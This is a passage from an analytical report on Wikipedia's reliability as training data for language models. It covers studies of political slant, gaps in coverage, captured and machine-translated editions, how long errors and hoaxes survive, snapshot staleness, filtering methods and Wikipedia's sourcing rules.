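They need both numbers because a Democratic article and a Republican one can average out to zero slant.

| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Share with at least one party phrase | 73% | 34% |
| Slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
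| Bias per 1,000 words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Wikipedia's articles leaned slightly further toward the Democrats than Britannica's, and their bias, measured as distance from zero slant, was about twice as large. Much of the difference comes from article length. A longer article has more chances to use a party phrase, and two thirds of Britannica's articles used none, so they scored zero. When Greenstein and Zhu held length constant, the gap in bias fell from 0.074 to 0.023 and the gap in slant from 0.036 to 0.013.

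Wikipedia is less biased per word, but this reversal deserves little weight. Doubling an article's length adds only about 0.02 to its bias, so dividing by length makes almost any long article look more neutral than a short one.

Heavily edited articles were less biased. Bias was about 0.01 lower in articles with twice as many edits, so an article would need roughly five times as many edits to close the remaining gap of 0.023. The average article already had 1,924 edits. According to the draft, the most-edited quarter of the articles matched Britannica, but the typical article didn't. The analysis compares different articles at one date, so it doesn't prove that more editing would have fixed the rest.

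Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, an account of the pair's earlier research, explains that Wikipedia's political coverage became more neutral on average mainly because newer articles leaned less, or leaned the other way, and came to outnumber the old ones. Editing seems to have contributed little, and many old articles kept most of their slant.

The gap with Britannica also depended on the subject. Out of 23 topics, Wikipedia was significantly more Democratic on civil rights, corporations, education and government, and more Republican on immigration. The results for corporations and immigration are weak because they are significant only at the 10% level, which about two of 23 topics would reach by chance. Government had by far the largest sample, 1,183 article pairs, and one of the widest gaps, with an average slant of −0.14 in Wikipedia and −0.05 in Britannica. On foreign policy,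 with 524 pairs, the two encyclopedias had the same average.

This method doesn't measure whether a statement is true or whether an article leaves out an embarrassing fact. An article that quotes "death tax" in order to criticize the phrase scores the same as one that adopts it. An attack that uses none of the 1,000 phrases counts as neutral, although Greenstein and Zhu looked for differences between articles with no party phrases and articles whose phrases cancel out, and found none. Some phrases, such as "Saddam Hussein", have no neutral alternative, but the results held when the researchers kept only the 638 phrases that have one. The phrases are also American and date from 2005, so the method can't measure slant in articles about Polish history or about disputes that began later.

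### Sentiment toward politicians

Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, measured slant without relying on party vocabulary. He took 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organizations, and sampled up to 200 paragraphs mentioning each from an October 2022 snapshot. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated every mention as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Right-leaning US presidents, members of Congress, governors and Supreme Court justices got lower average scores than their left-leaning counterparts, as did right-leaning prime ministers of Western countries. Rozado calls the tendency "mild to moderate". He found no such difference for American think tanks and a negligible one for British members of Parliament.

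The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the report. Bayer (2024), in a review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, credits Rozado with using existing lists of names and releasing the data, but notes that nobody checked GPT-3.5's ratings against human judgment. Rozado did confirm that words like "prosperity" scored well and words like "disease" scored badly, but that is a much easier test. Checking the ratings against human judgment matters because some paragraphs in the released data were rated positive or negative even though they contain no judgment by Wikipedia's editors. One counted as positive toward the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, because it listed a fellowship there among a retired politician's new posts. Another counted as negative because it reported that a labor union had clashed with the institute.

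Bayer's deeper objection is that Rozado treats equal sentiment toward left and right as neutral. Accurate articles would fail that test if one side's politicians had been through more scandals. Eight of Rozado's ten groups of people and organizations were American, while Wikipedia's editors and sources are international. The direction of the bias can also change with the country. Bayer cites a study that found a small to medium coverage bias against center-left members of parliament in Germany and France. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the lowest score and Scott Morrison tied for the highest, though both led Australia's main conservative party.

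These objections weaken Rozado's conclusion that Wikipedia breaks its own policy, but they don't explain the pattern away. Nobody has shown that the reliable sources lean the same way, and Bayer presents some of the alternatives as speculation. The origin of the pattern matters less for training data than for Wikipedia's editors, because a model is exposed to the same associations whether editors introduced them or copied them from newspapers.

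Two studies from 2026 compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to rate full articles on 1,394 government members from many countries. Bias was reported in 29.7% of the ratings of Wikipedia and 39% of the ratings of Grokipedia, and all four models, including Grok, rated Wikipedia as more neutral.

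The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Claude found bias in 65% of the Wikipedia articles and DeepSeek in 10%, and Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to check which was more accurate. Wikipedia's articles tended to favor politicians whose parties support LGBT equality and immigration, but did not lean significantly on economic policy. The effects were small. A politician whose party was one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality scored 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale.

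Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, ran a classifier over Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of American politicians to estimate how conservative each biography's author seemed. For 1,022 politicians with congressional voting records, the estimate rose with the politician's conservatism, and it rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. However, the classifier can't distinguish taking sides from describing a position, so a plain report that a senator opposes abortion may register as conservative writing. Wikipedia's slope is therefore poor evidence of slant, but Grokipedia's steeper slope is better evidence because both encyclopedias describe the same people. It suggests that replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia in pretraining data would add slant.

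### Which editors stay

If slant comes partly from who edits, a politically mixed group should write better articles. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, tested this on about 230,000 English articles about politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism and conservatism. They used the variance of these scores to measure how mixed an article's editors were. A program that Wikimedia's researchers had trained on article content then graded each article's quality from "stub" to "featured article".

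Mixed groups had better grades in all three areas. For political articles, one extra unit of variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57, against about 2 for social issues and science. That striking number needs a sense of scale. On a scale from −1 to +1, one unit of variance is the difference between complete agreement and an even split between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the calculation used the raw variance, a rise of that size would multiply the odds by

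18.57^0.04 = 1.12

which is an improvement of 12%.

The measurements are also rough. Someone who edits articles about conservatism may be criticizing it, and in a survey of 28 editors, the scores correlated at only 0.35 with the party they said they supported. The quality grade doesn't test whether an article is true or fair. The talk pages support the idea more directly, since mixed groups argued at greater length, cited Wikipedia's policies more often and had fewer toxic exchanges. *Wikipedia and Westminster* (2020) found mild political sorting among the people who edit the articles on Britain's 650 members of Parliament.

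In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, Steinsson (2023) tracked the opening passages of 63 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and political extremism from 2001 to 2020. He rated each on a five-step scale, from presenting a fringe view as normal to stating in Wikipedia's own voice that the view is wrong. In the middle of the scale, the text emphasizes the experts and evidence against the view but still gives its supporters room for a rebuttal. Many older articles began near the permissive end and moved toward the critical one, and none moved back. For example, the homeopathy article used to report what advocates and critics said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscience.

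The wording of the neutrality policy allowed both versions. According to Steinsson, editors who wanted firm statements won some early disputes, including arbitration cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. Their opponents then gave up, adapted, or were banned for breaking rules, which made the next dispute easier to win. In 2017 editors voted to stop accepting the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for facts, and they rejected 38 more outlets over the next four years. Steinsson argues that earlier attempts to reject sources had failed because the editors who blocked them were still active. The gradual change began well before the political shocks of 2016, so those can't be the main cause.

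Editors' new reading of Wikipedia's neutrality policy made its articles on subjects like homeopathy and climate change more truthful, so a model trained on the newer text has better evidence to learn from. But Steinsson groups editors sympathetic to conservatism with supporters of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories in the camp that lost the dispute. If both groups left together, the change that improved the homeopathy article also drove away some of the editors most likely to object to a slanted article on taxes. Larry Sanger, the Wikipedia cofounder who wrote the original policy, has condemned the new reading. The 63 Wikipedia articles Steinsson studied all concern subjects that people have linked to fringe views, so they can't show whether ordinary political coverage got worse.

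### Missing people and places

Gaps are easier to measure than slant. According to Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes missing biographies, about 15% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women in late 2014 and about 20% ten years later. The physicist Donna Strickland had no article until she won a Nobel Prize in October 2018, and a reviewer had rejected a draft about her that spring. In 2011 Joseph Reagle and Lauren Rhue found that Wikipedia had more biographies of women than Britannica did, but that the women in Britannica were more likely than the men in it to be missing from Wikipedia.

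The baseline is a problem here too. Bayer notes, as an example, that Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, was 97% male in 2024 because 97% of the winners were men. A share of 20% therefore combines the effects of past discrimination, the habits of the newspapers and historians that editors cite, and editors' own choices. Reagle and Rhue's comparison is more useful because it starts from people whom another encyclopedia's editors had already judged worth including.

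Coverage is at least as uneven by geography. In 2014, Mark Graham and colleagues at Oxford mapped 3.3 million articles with geographical coordinates from 44 language editions. Slightly more than half were about places inside a circle around western and central Europe that covers about 2.5% of the world's land. Vlahos and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked for 6,846 people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Only 1,836 (27%) had articles in both English Wikipedia and Grokipedia. The count doesn't show how many were missing from each encyclopedia, but national officeholders like these should be among the easiest people to find sources for.

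Repeating Wikipedia in training can't correct such gaps. If a fifth of its biographies are about women, that share stays the same after five epochs, and the repeated text displaces other sources that might have covered the missing people.

### Captured and machine-translated editions

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors and administrators. Johnson and colleagues count 126 with a page corresponding to the English neutrality policy. An edition can have such a policy and still be slanted, as the Croatian edition was from about 2011 to 2020, when a small group of administrators with far-right views controlled it and blocked editors who disagreed. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, including those at the Jasenovac concentration camp. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised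 students not to use the site.

The Serbian edition, which is similar in size and age, largely escaped this. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the two and reports that political division among Serbian editors was cited as a strength, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding. Opposing camps made it hard for any single group to take over. Two editions are too few to isolate the cause, but the Croatian case shows that an edition can have thousands of articles, active administrators and a neutrality rule and still be unreliable on its own country's history.

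A large edition can also have slanted coverage of a particular topic. In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Holocaust Research*, the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein examined English Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust in Poland, using 25 Wikipedia articles and nearly 300 talk pages and other internal discussions. They argued that a small group of committed editors had exaggerated Polish help to Jews and minimized Polish antisemitism and collaboration with the Nazis.

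Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that rules on editors' behavior, opened a case and barred several editors from the subject. It didn't rule on the historians' central complaint, that the articles were inaccurate. Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist and one of the editors the historians had criticized, responded in the journal *Holocaust Studies* in 2025. He disputed their evidence, rejected the charge of a deliberate campaign and accused them of relying on a banned editor's claims.

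Grabowski and Klein chose their articles to document a pattern, so their study can't be used to estimate an error rate for the subject. Konieczny's reply also calls for caution, because he was defending his own conduct. Developers need to know whether the errors lean the same way, whether or not anyone intended them to, and at least one serious falsehood did. English Wikipedia stated that the Germans had killed some 200,000 Poles at a camp in Warsaw, many of them in gas chambers that historians say never existed. Other articles repeated the claim until editors removed it in 2019, so anyone checking one article against another could have found that they agreed.

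Small editions can fail because they lack editors who know the language. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles in the Scots edition. Machine translation has made it much easier to produce articles in a language the editor doesn't know. Volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of their editions' articles were uncorrected machine translations, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025. One article in the Greenlandic edition gave Canada's population as 41. The edition's administrator, who had found almost no articles by Greenlandic speakers, asked Wikimedia to close it, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed.

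Those percentages are volunteers' estimates. Machine translation can work well when a fluent editor corrects the result, but without that correction, a model trained on the text can learn faulty grammar and invented words as well as factual errors. For a language with little other text online, Wikipedia may be one of the largest sources, and translation programs trained on it can produce more bad articles. A high article count doesn't indicate quality. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles, and a Swedish linguist's program wrote most of them.

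### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared lean

A random error follows no pattern shared with other errors. One editor makes a battle a year too early, another makes a treaty a year too late, and over many articles the mistakes roughly cancel. Editors who share a lean produce errors that point the same way. A false statement that fits such a pattern is a coherent error. If *b* is the shared lean and *σ* is the spread of the articles' individual errors, the typical error in an average of *n* articles is

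√(*b*² + *σ*² ÷ *n*)

Greenstein and Zhu's figures can illustrate this if we treat Britannica as neutral. The shared lean is 0.036, and the spread is about 0.21. The typical error is 0.21 for a single article, almost all of it from individual variation, but falls to 0.042 for 100 articles and 0.036 for all 3,918. Adding articles reduces only the error from individual variation, so the shared lean remains.

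The usual checks can't detect slant that articles share. A search for contradictions, like the one by Semnani and colleagues, would find little in a set of articles that all minimize the same crime.

A single reliability score for Wikipedia hides such areas because they are small. Suppose that 1% of facts are false in most of an edition, but 20% are false in one captured topic that makes up a hundredth of the text. The overall error rate is

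0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%

A developer who sees 1.19% instead of 1% would have no reason to change the mixture weight, so they would repeat the captured topic as often as everything else.

Scoring each language edition separately would be an obvious improvement, and would have flagged the Croatian and Greenlandic editions. Scores by topic also make sense. Editors of English Wikipedia demand stronger sources for medical claims than for most others, which may help explain why its drug information compared so well with textbooks. But narrower topics have less evidence to base a score on. Greenstein and Zhu had nearly 4,000 pairs of articles, but only 13 were about abortion and 9 about guns, too few to set a weight for either subject.

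## How quickly errors are corrected and which ones a snapshot keeps

Wikipedia's editors remove some errors within seconds and overlook others for years. A snapshot includes only the errors present when it is made. The amount of false text in a training corpus therefore depends both on how often people make errors and on the error lifetime, which is the time between a false statement's insertion and its removal.

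Most of the errors in a Wikipedia snapshot are ones that nobody noticed, and they last longer than the typical error. The best-known measurements of error lifetime are medians of a few minutes. These are mostly accurate, and many people have concluded from them that editors correct errors almost at once, but a median describes only the typical error.

### Vandalism that lasts minutes

The belief in rapid repair goes back to a 2004 paper by Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*. After visualizing the edit histories of more than 70 articles, they searched for mass deletions across the whole database as it stood in May 2003, when Wikipedia had about 130,000 articles. They defined a mass deletion as a version at least 90% shorter than the longest earlier version of the page, and left out redirects and edits by administrators.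 They found 3,574, and half lasted less than three minutes. In 47 cases the remaining text contained a particular obscenity, and half of those lasted less than two minutes.

The same table gives the averages, which people quote much less often. The mean lifetime of a mass deletion was 7.7 days, almost 4,000 times the median of 2.8 minutes. Some of the slow cases were probably legitimate, because many of the deletions looked well intentioned on closer inspection. But the 47 obscene ones all looked malicious and still lasted 1.8 days on average. The loss of nine tenths of a page's text is also about the easiest damage to notice.

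Three years later, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated how many readers saw the damage. They went through 57.6 million revisions up to October 2006 and counted a revision as damaged if a later editor restored an exact earlier version with a comment that suggested vandalism. They used server logs and traffic records to estimate how often people had opened each damaged version. Editors repaired 42% of the 2.1 million incidents within about one view, but 11% lasted for more than 100 views, and 1,260 (0.06%) lasted for more than 10,000.

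This method identifies damage by its repair, so it misses any error that was still unrepaired when the study ended. It also mostly measures crude damage. Three judges read 308 incidents and found nonsense in 53%, offensive text in 28%, and misinformation, such as a changed date, in only 20%. They agreed less often about misinformation than about any other specific kind of damage.

Weighting damage by page views makes sense for readers but not for training, because a model goes through the article on a village as many times as the article on a president. An error that no human reader saw therefore counts as much as one that thousands saw. Having many readers doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. In early 2006 somebody deleted the whole text of the article "Message",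 and people opened it about 120,000 times in the 35 hours before anyone restored it.

Automatic tools make repair faster. ClueBot NG, a program that reverts likely vandalism, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these outages as natural experiments and found that the time to revert an edit almost doubled while the program was down. Other editors and tools eventually reverted the bad edits it would normally have caught, so its main contribution was speed, at least for the kind of vandalism it detects.

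### False claims that sound plausible

Obscenities and blank pages are easy to notice, so researchers have also planted false claims that are harder to spot. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes a test by Alexander Halavais, a professor who expected obscure errors to last for some time. One of the planted errors was that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Volunteers removed all of the errors within three hours.

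That result may overstate how well Wikipedia corrects errors. An editor who catches one false claim often checks the same user's other edits, so one discovery can lead to the removal of a whole batch of planted errors. The philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to limit this effect in a test in November and December 2007. Even so, *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports that editors on patrol for vandals fixed 20% to 25% of the claims.

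*Fibs in the Wikipedia*, Magnus's raw data, lists 36 false claims in articles about philosophers and related subjects. Within 48 hours editors had reverted 15, marked 3 as needing a citation and left 18 alone. The corrections follow no obvious pattern. A claim that a wild dog had mauled the young Søren Kierkegaard lasted two minutes. A claim that a drunken Hegel had run naked through a foyer, chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin, lasted almost eight hours. Nobody fixed the claim that Bertrand Russell had published poems under the name Christian Bellows.

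Anderson gives a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes, but that can include only the claims that somebody acted on. Half of the 36 claims got no response within 48 hours, so the median for all of them was about two days or longer. The result is worse for a training corpus because developers typically strip the "citation needed" tags that warn readers. A corpus built from a snapshot taken after 48 hours would have contained 21 of the 36 claims (58%) without any warning.

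Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and reports "surprisingly similar results". Wikipedia had added ClueBot NG and other automatic defenses between the two tests. These tools don't seem to have made much difference to politely worded false claims, though two small tests can't rule out a modest improvement.

People also invent whole articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Volunteers check new articles soon after their creation, and editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. That share rose to only 92% after a day and 96% after a month, and 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year. These figures cover only the hoaxes that editors eventually discovered, so the true share of long-lived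 ones is higher.

Hoaxes also became more likely to survive the longer they lasted. A new hoax had about a 1% chance of lasting a year, but one that had survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never took place, held "good article" status for about five years before somebody exposed it in 2012. Careful formatting helps explain such cases. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one invented, and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust whichever article looked more like a normal Wikipedia page.

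### Articles that events overtake

An article can also become misleading even if no one edits it. *Researchers Say FDA Should Take More Active Role* (Gaffney, 2014) summarizes a study of how quickly editors add new safety warnings to Wikipedia articles about drugs. The researchers checked the articles on the 22 prescription drugs for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new safety warnings in 2011 and 2012.

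Editors added the new information to 41% of the articles within two weeks and to another 23% later. The other 36% still lacked it more than a year after the warning. The late additions took 42 days on average, according to HospiMedica's *Wikipedia dominates internet drug information*, and articles about drugs for common diseases tended to be updated sooner. Views of the articles rose by 175% on the day of an announcement, so a lack of readers doesn't explain the delays. The sample had only 22 drugs, so the 95% interval around the 36% runs from about 20% to 57%, but even 20% is a high share of articles to be missing drug safety information.

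Citations of retracted papers last even longer. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 of them through the revision histories of 900 English articles. Editors had added 51.5% of the citations before the retraction and another 20.1% afterward without mentioning the retraction in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited.

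The median varies widely by field. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives medians of 228 days for the physical sciences, 1,846 days for the health sciences and 2,720 days, or more than seven years, for the life sciences. Citations to heavily cited papers also took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

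The number of these citations doesn't measure how many statements are false, because a sentence can be true even if the paper it cites is worthless. Only about half of the citations involved papers that journals had retracted for fraud or error, and retracted papers make up only about 0.034% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites. Shi, Yu and colleagues also counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's text. A note in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot usually leaves one, didn't count. This test may be harsh on Wikipedia, but it suits the study of training data, because a model trained only on the article's prose isn't trained on notes in the reference list.

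### What the copy contains

All of these lifetimes affect a snapshot through one formula:

expected number of live errors = errors added per day × mean lifetime in days

The formula is a form of Little's law, from queueing theory. It holds when the rate of new errors and their lifetimes stay steady. It uses the mean lifetime, so a very short median lifetime doesn't guarantee a clean snapshot.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose people add 100 false statements to Wikipedia every day. Of these, 95 last one hour and the other 5 last 200 days. On any given day, the number of each kind on the site is:

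95 × 1/24 = about 4

5 × 200 = 1,000

The median lifetime of an error is one hour, and the mean is ten days. A study of repair speed could truthfully report that editors fix 95% of errors within an hour, but a developer who downloads a snapshot gets 1,004 errors, and 1,000 of them come from the 5% of added errors that take longer to fix.

In this example, how quickly obvious vandalism is repaired hardly affects the snapshot. If ClueBot NG went down and the short-lived errors lasted twice as long, the snapshot would contain 4 more errors. If editors caught one more of the five slow errors each day, it would contain 200 fewer. By the same formula, a higher rate of plausible mistakes, for instance from AI-written additions, would increase the number in a snapshot even if editors worked as quickly as before.

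The real data are similarly lopsided. Of every 100 hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied, editors flagged 90 within an hour, and one lasted for more than a year. Those 90 were live for at most 90 hours in total, while the long-lived one was live for at least 365 days, so a snapshot was about 97 times as likely to catch that one as to catch any of the 90.

In *Study of vandalism survival times*, Cobb (2009) searched the histories of 100 random articles for the latest clear case of vandalism in each. Seventy-five had none. Editors had corrected the vandalism in 23 of the other 25, with a median lifetime of four minutes. The 23 published lifetimes add up to 119 days, and a single case accounts for 106 of them. In the remaining two articles, nobody had corrected the vandalism until Cobb found it. One was a subtle change from February 2007 that had stood for 839 days, about seven times as long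 as all 23 corrected cases combined.

Cobb argued that the mean lifetime of vandalism is infinite. In this model, the share of cases still uncorrected after a time *t* falls in proportion to *t*^−*α*, with *α* between about 0.25 and 0.40, which is too slow a decline for the average to settle. The number of live errors then never levels off. In an encyclopedia of age *T*, it grows in proportion to *T*^(1−*α*). With *α* at 0.3, doubling the encyclopedia's age would multiply the number of live errors by

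2^0.7 = 1.6

even if people added errors at a constant rate. Twenty-five cases are far too few to establish what happens over decades, so the 1.6 shouldn't be taken literally. But the argument is a good reason not to assume that an encyclopedia gets cleaner as it gets older.

### After the snapshot

Later corrections to Wikipedia don't change a copy that a developer has already made. In the example, editors would have fixed all 1,004 errors on the live site within 200 days of the snapshot, but the snapshot would still contain all of them when a developer trained a model on it a year later. Delays this long are normal. The Wikipedia text used to train Olmo 3 was more than two years old when the model came out.

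If people add and correct errors at steady rates, an old snapshot contains about as many planted errors and slips as a new one, though the particular errors differ. It does contain more outdated statements, because it isn't updated when a town's population changes, a minister leaves office, or a regulator issues a warning about a drug.

A fresh snapshot helps, but it doesn't remove the older copies of Wikipedia's text that other sites have made. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how much such old text affects models. They collected versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different dates and computed how well a model predicted the words of each version. They call the date of the version it predicts best the model's effective cutoff. This date often differed from the cutoff the developers stated, so the stated cutoff often didn't describe the model's knowledge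 of Wikipedia.

Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. Recent web crawls contain a good deal of old material, since a crawler may find pages that nobody has updated for years. Deduplication programs also often miss copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain in the data beside the current one.

A correction in the newest snapshot may therefore be outnumbered by older copies of the error. Suppose a developer trains a model with five passes over a snapshot that has the right date and one pass over 20 web pages that still have the old, wrong one. The model sees the right date 5 times and the wrong date 20 times. *Dated Data* tested whole articles and models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how often a model repeats an old error instead of the correction. It does show that using a recent snapshot doesn't by itself give a model recent knowledge.

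### Waiting before using the text

A plain snapshot leaves out the revision history, which shows how long each sentence has stood and who has edited the page since it was added. Curators could use that history to look for reliable text, though it may not be a dependable guide.

The simplest rule is to use the latest version of each article that stood unchanged for at least a week. This removes all four of the short-lived errors in the example, along with the 5 × 7 = 35 slow errors introduced in the past seven days. But editors corrected 35 older errors during the same week, and those corrected versions haven't stood for a week either. If nobody has made other edits to those pages, the rule selects the earlier versions, which still contain the errors. These 35 restored errors offset the 35 avoided, so the developer still gets 1,000 slow errors.

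A better method is to take two copies a week apart and keep only the statements that appear in both. The 35 slow errors that editors correct during the week then drop out, and 965 remain. A longer gap removes more:

| Method | One-hour errors left | 200-day errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain snapshot | 4 | 1,000 |
| Latest version that stood for a week | 0 | 1,000 |
| Statements in both of two copies, a week apart | 0 | 965 |
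| Statements in both of two copies, 100 days apart | 0 | 500 |

A gap of 200 days would remove all the slow errors in the example, but only because each lasts exactly that long. Real errors have no maximum lifetime, and half of the problem citations that Shi, Yu and colleagues studied lasted more than 3.68 years, so the same gap would leave most of those in place.

A developer who waits and keeps only what appears in both copies also loses every true statement that editors added in between. With a gap of 100 days, the losses would include new drug warnings that editors had added promptly, leaving the developer with less complete articles.

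A short wait is still worthwhile because a snapshot can include a malicious edit that nobody has reverted yet. A week or two is enough to avoid this and loses little, but it won't remove most false statements.

### Scoring text by what it survives

The number of days a change survives doesn't show whether a hundred people edited the page in that time or nobody opened it. In 2007 the computer scientists Thomas Adler and Luca de Alfaro proposed a reputation system based on edits rather than days. As Priedhorsky and colleagues describe it, the system treats a change as short-lived if later editors undo at least 80% of it within a few edits. Authors whose changes last get a good reputation, and Adler and de Alfaro found that reputation predicted well whether an author's text would persist.

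They and their colleagues then built WikiTrust, which gave each word of an article a trust score. A word's score started from its author's reputation and rose when editors with good reputations revised the page and left the word unchanged.

How much such survival should count depends on how likely each editor was to notice the error. Suppose that 2% of new statements are false, that each later editor has a 10% chance of removing a false one, and that nobody removes a true one. If a statement has survived 20 revisions, the probability that it is false is

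0.02 × 0.9²⁰ ÷ (0.02 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.98) = 0.25%

which is a large improvement on 2%. After a single revision, though, the probability is still 1.8%. And if the error is subtle enough that each editor has only a 1% chance of catching it, 20 revisions reduce the probability only to 1.6%.

So WikiTrust should work reasonably well for visible errors on busy pages, but a snapshot contains few of those anyway. It should do much worse with the slowly corrected errors in the example. A claim's survival on a rarely read page is weak evidence that it is true, even after many years. One error in Bayer's test of featured articles, a vandal's false floor count, lasted five years.

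An edit to a page doesn't mean that the editor checked the rest of it. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction of the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with invented text. The next day someone deleted the invented text but didn't restore the introduction. The article went through five more revisions before an editor repaired it in February 2006. A survival score would have counted each of those revisions in favor of the damaged text.

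Predicting survival is also a poor test of such a system, because false text can last just as long. A hoax that has lasted a month is more likely than a new one to last another month, so a score could predict survival very well and still rate old hoaxes highly. The problem is worse in an edition that one group controls, such as the Croatian edition, where the text of the administrators who had taken over would have survived and their reputations would have risen.

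An author's editing record is probably more useful than the age of the text for identifying deliberate falsehoods. Kumar and colleagues found that established users with many earlier edits had created most legitimate articles, while people who wrote hoaxes tended to register an account for the purpose. An author's record is less useful for identifying honest mistakes, which experienced editors make too.

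### Predicting which edits will be reverted

Wikimedia also runs revert-risk models, which estimate the probability that somebody will revert an edit. They are trained on past edits that editors either reverted or kept. Volunteers can use the scores to decide which changes to check first, and a developer could use them to leave risky edits out of a snapshot.

The models learn from what editors noticed, so their training examples treat a false date that went unnoticed as an acceptable edit and an accurate sentence that was reverted during an argument as a bad one. The models should therefore be best at detecting the kind of error that editors already remove quickly.

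In the example, a model that found all of the one-hour errors and none of the others would remove 4 errors from the snapshot and leave 1,000. A model that found just 1% of the slowly corrected errors would remove 10. Overall accuracy is a misleading way to choose between such models because most of the errors it counts were reverted quickly. A better measure is the share of long-lived errors a model finds. Measuring this requires a test set of errors that editors discovered late, such as hoaxes that lasted for months.

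Some evidence suggests that a program can find such errors. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on features that a reader wouldn't normally see, such as the creator's edit history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before its own article existed. On the pairs where people picked the hoax 66% of the time, the classifier picked it 86% of the time. They also ran it on Wikipedia's revision history and found hoaxes that nobody had discovered.

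The classifier would still be a poor filter for training text, because real articles vastly outnumber hoaxes in a snapshot. Its 91% accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of each. If one article in 1,000 were a hoax and the classifier misclassified 9% of each kind, then in an encyclopedia of seven million articles it would catch about 6,400 of the 7,000 hoaxes and wrongly flag about 629,000 real articles. Discarding everything it flagged would remove about 99 real articles for every hoax, many of them presumably about obscure subjects that the rest of the training data barely covers. The classifier's scores would be more useful for deciding which articles people should check first.

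## What references vouch for and how false claims circulate

A curator who can't judge a sentence by how long it has been in the article might look at its references instead. A reference suggests that somebody checked the sentence against a source, but the strength of that evidence depends on what Wikipedia's rules require of a reference and where the cited source got its information.

### Verifiability

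Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a reliable, published source must "directly support" any claim that somebody might challenge. This means the source must contain the information explicitly, so editors may not combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains.

The rule applies even when editors are sure something is true. Someone who remembers what year a product came out can't add that year until a reliable source has published it. The policy used to phrase this as "verifiability, not truth", and a footnote still records the old wording. The principle suits a site run by volunteers, who can agree more easily on what a book contains than on whether it is right.

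The policy has some safeguards against errors in sources. Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources, and when reliable sources disagree, editors are supposed to report the disagreement. Neither safeguard helps much with an ordinary-looking date that one newspaper got wrong and no other source has contradicted.

### How editors rate sources

Wikipedia's editors decide which sources are reliable. They debate individual cases on a public noticeboard and hold formal discussions on the most disputed ones. Since 2018 the English edition has collected the results in a list of "perennial sources", which are sources that editors keep arguing about. The list has five ratings: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated (which rules out nearly all uses) and blacklisted (for persistent spam).

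Many ratings depend on the subject or the date, so a single score for each web address would lose information. Editors trust Fox News less on politics and science than on other topics. They rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner bought it, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, the introduction to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, says that a good source may be unreliable on technical subjects outside its expertise, and that even a very poor source can sometimes support routine facts about itself.

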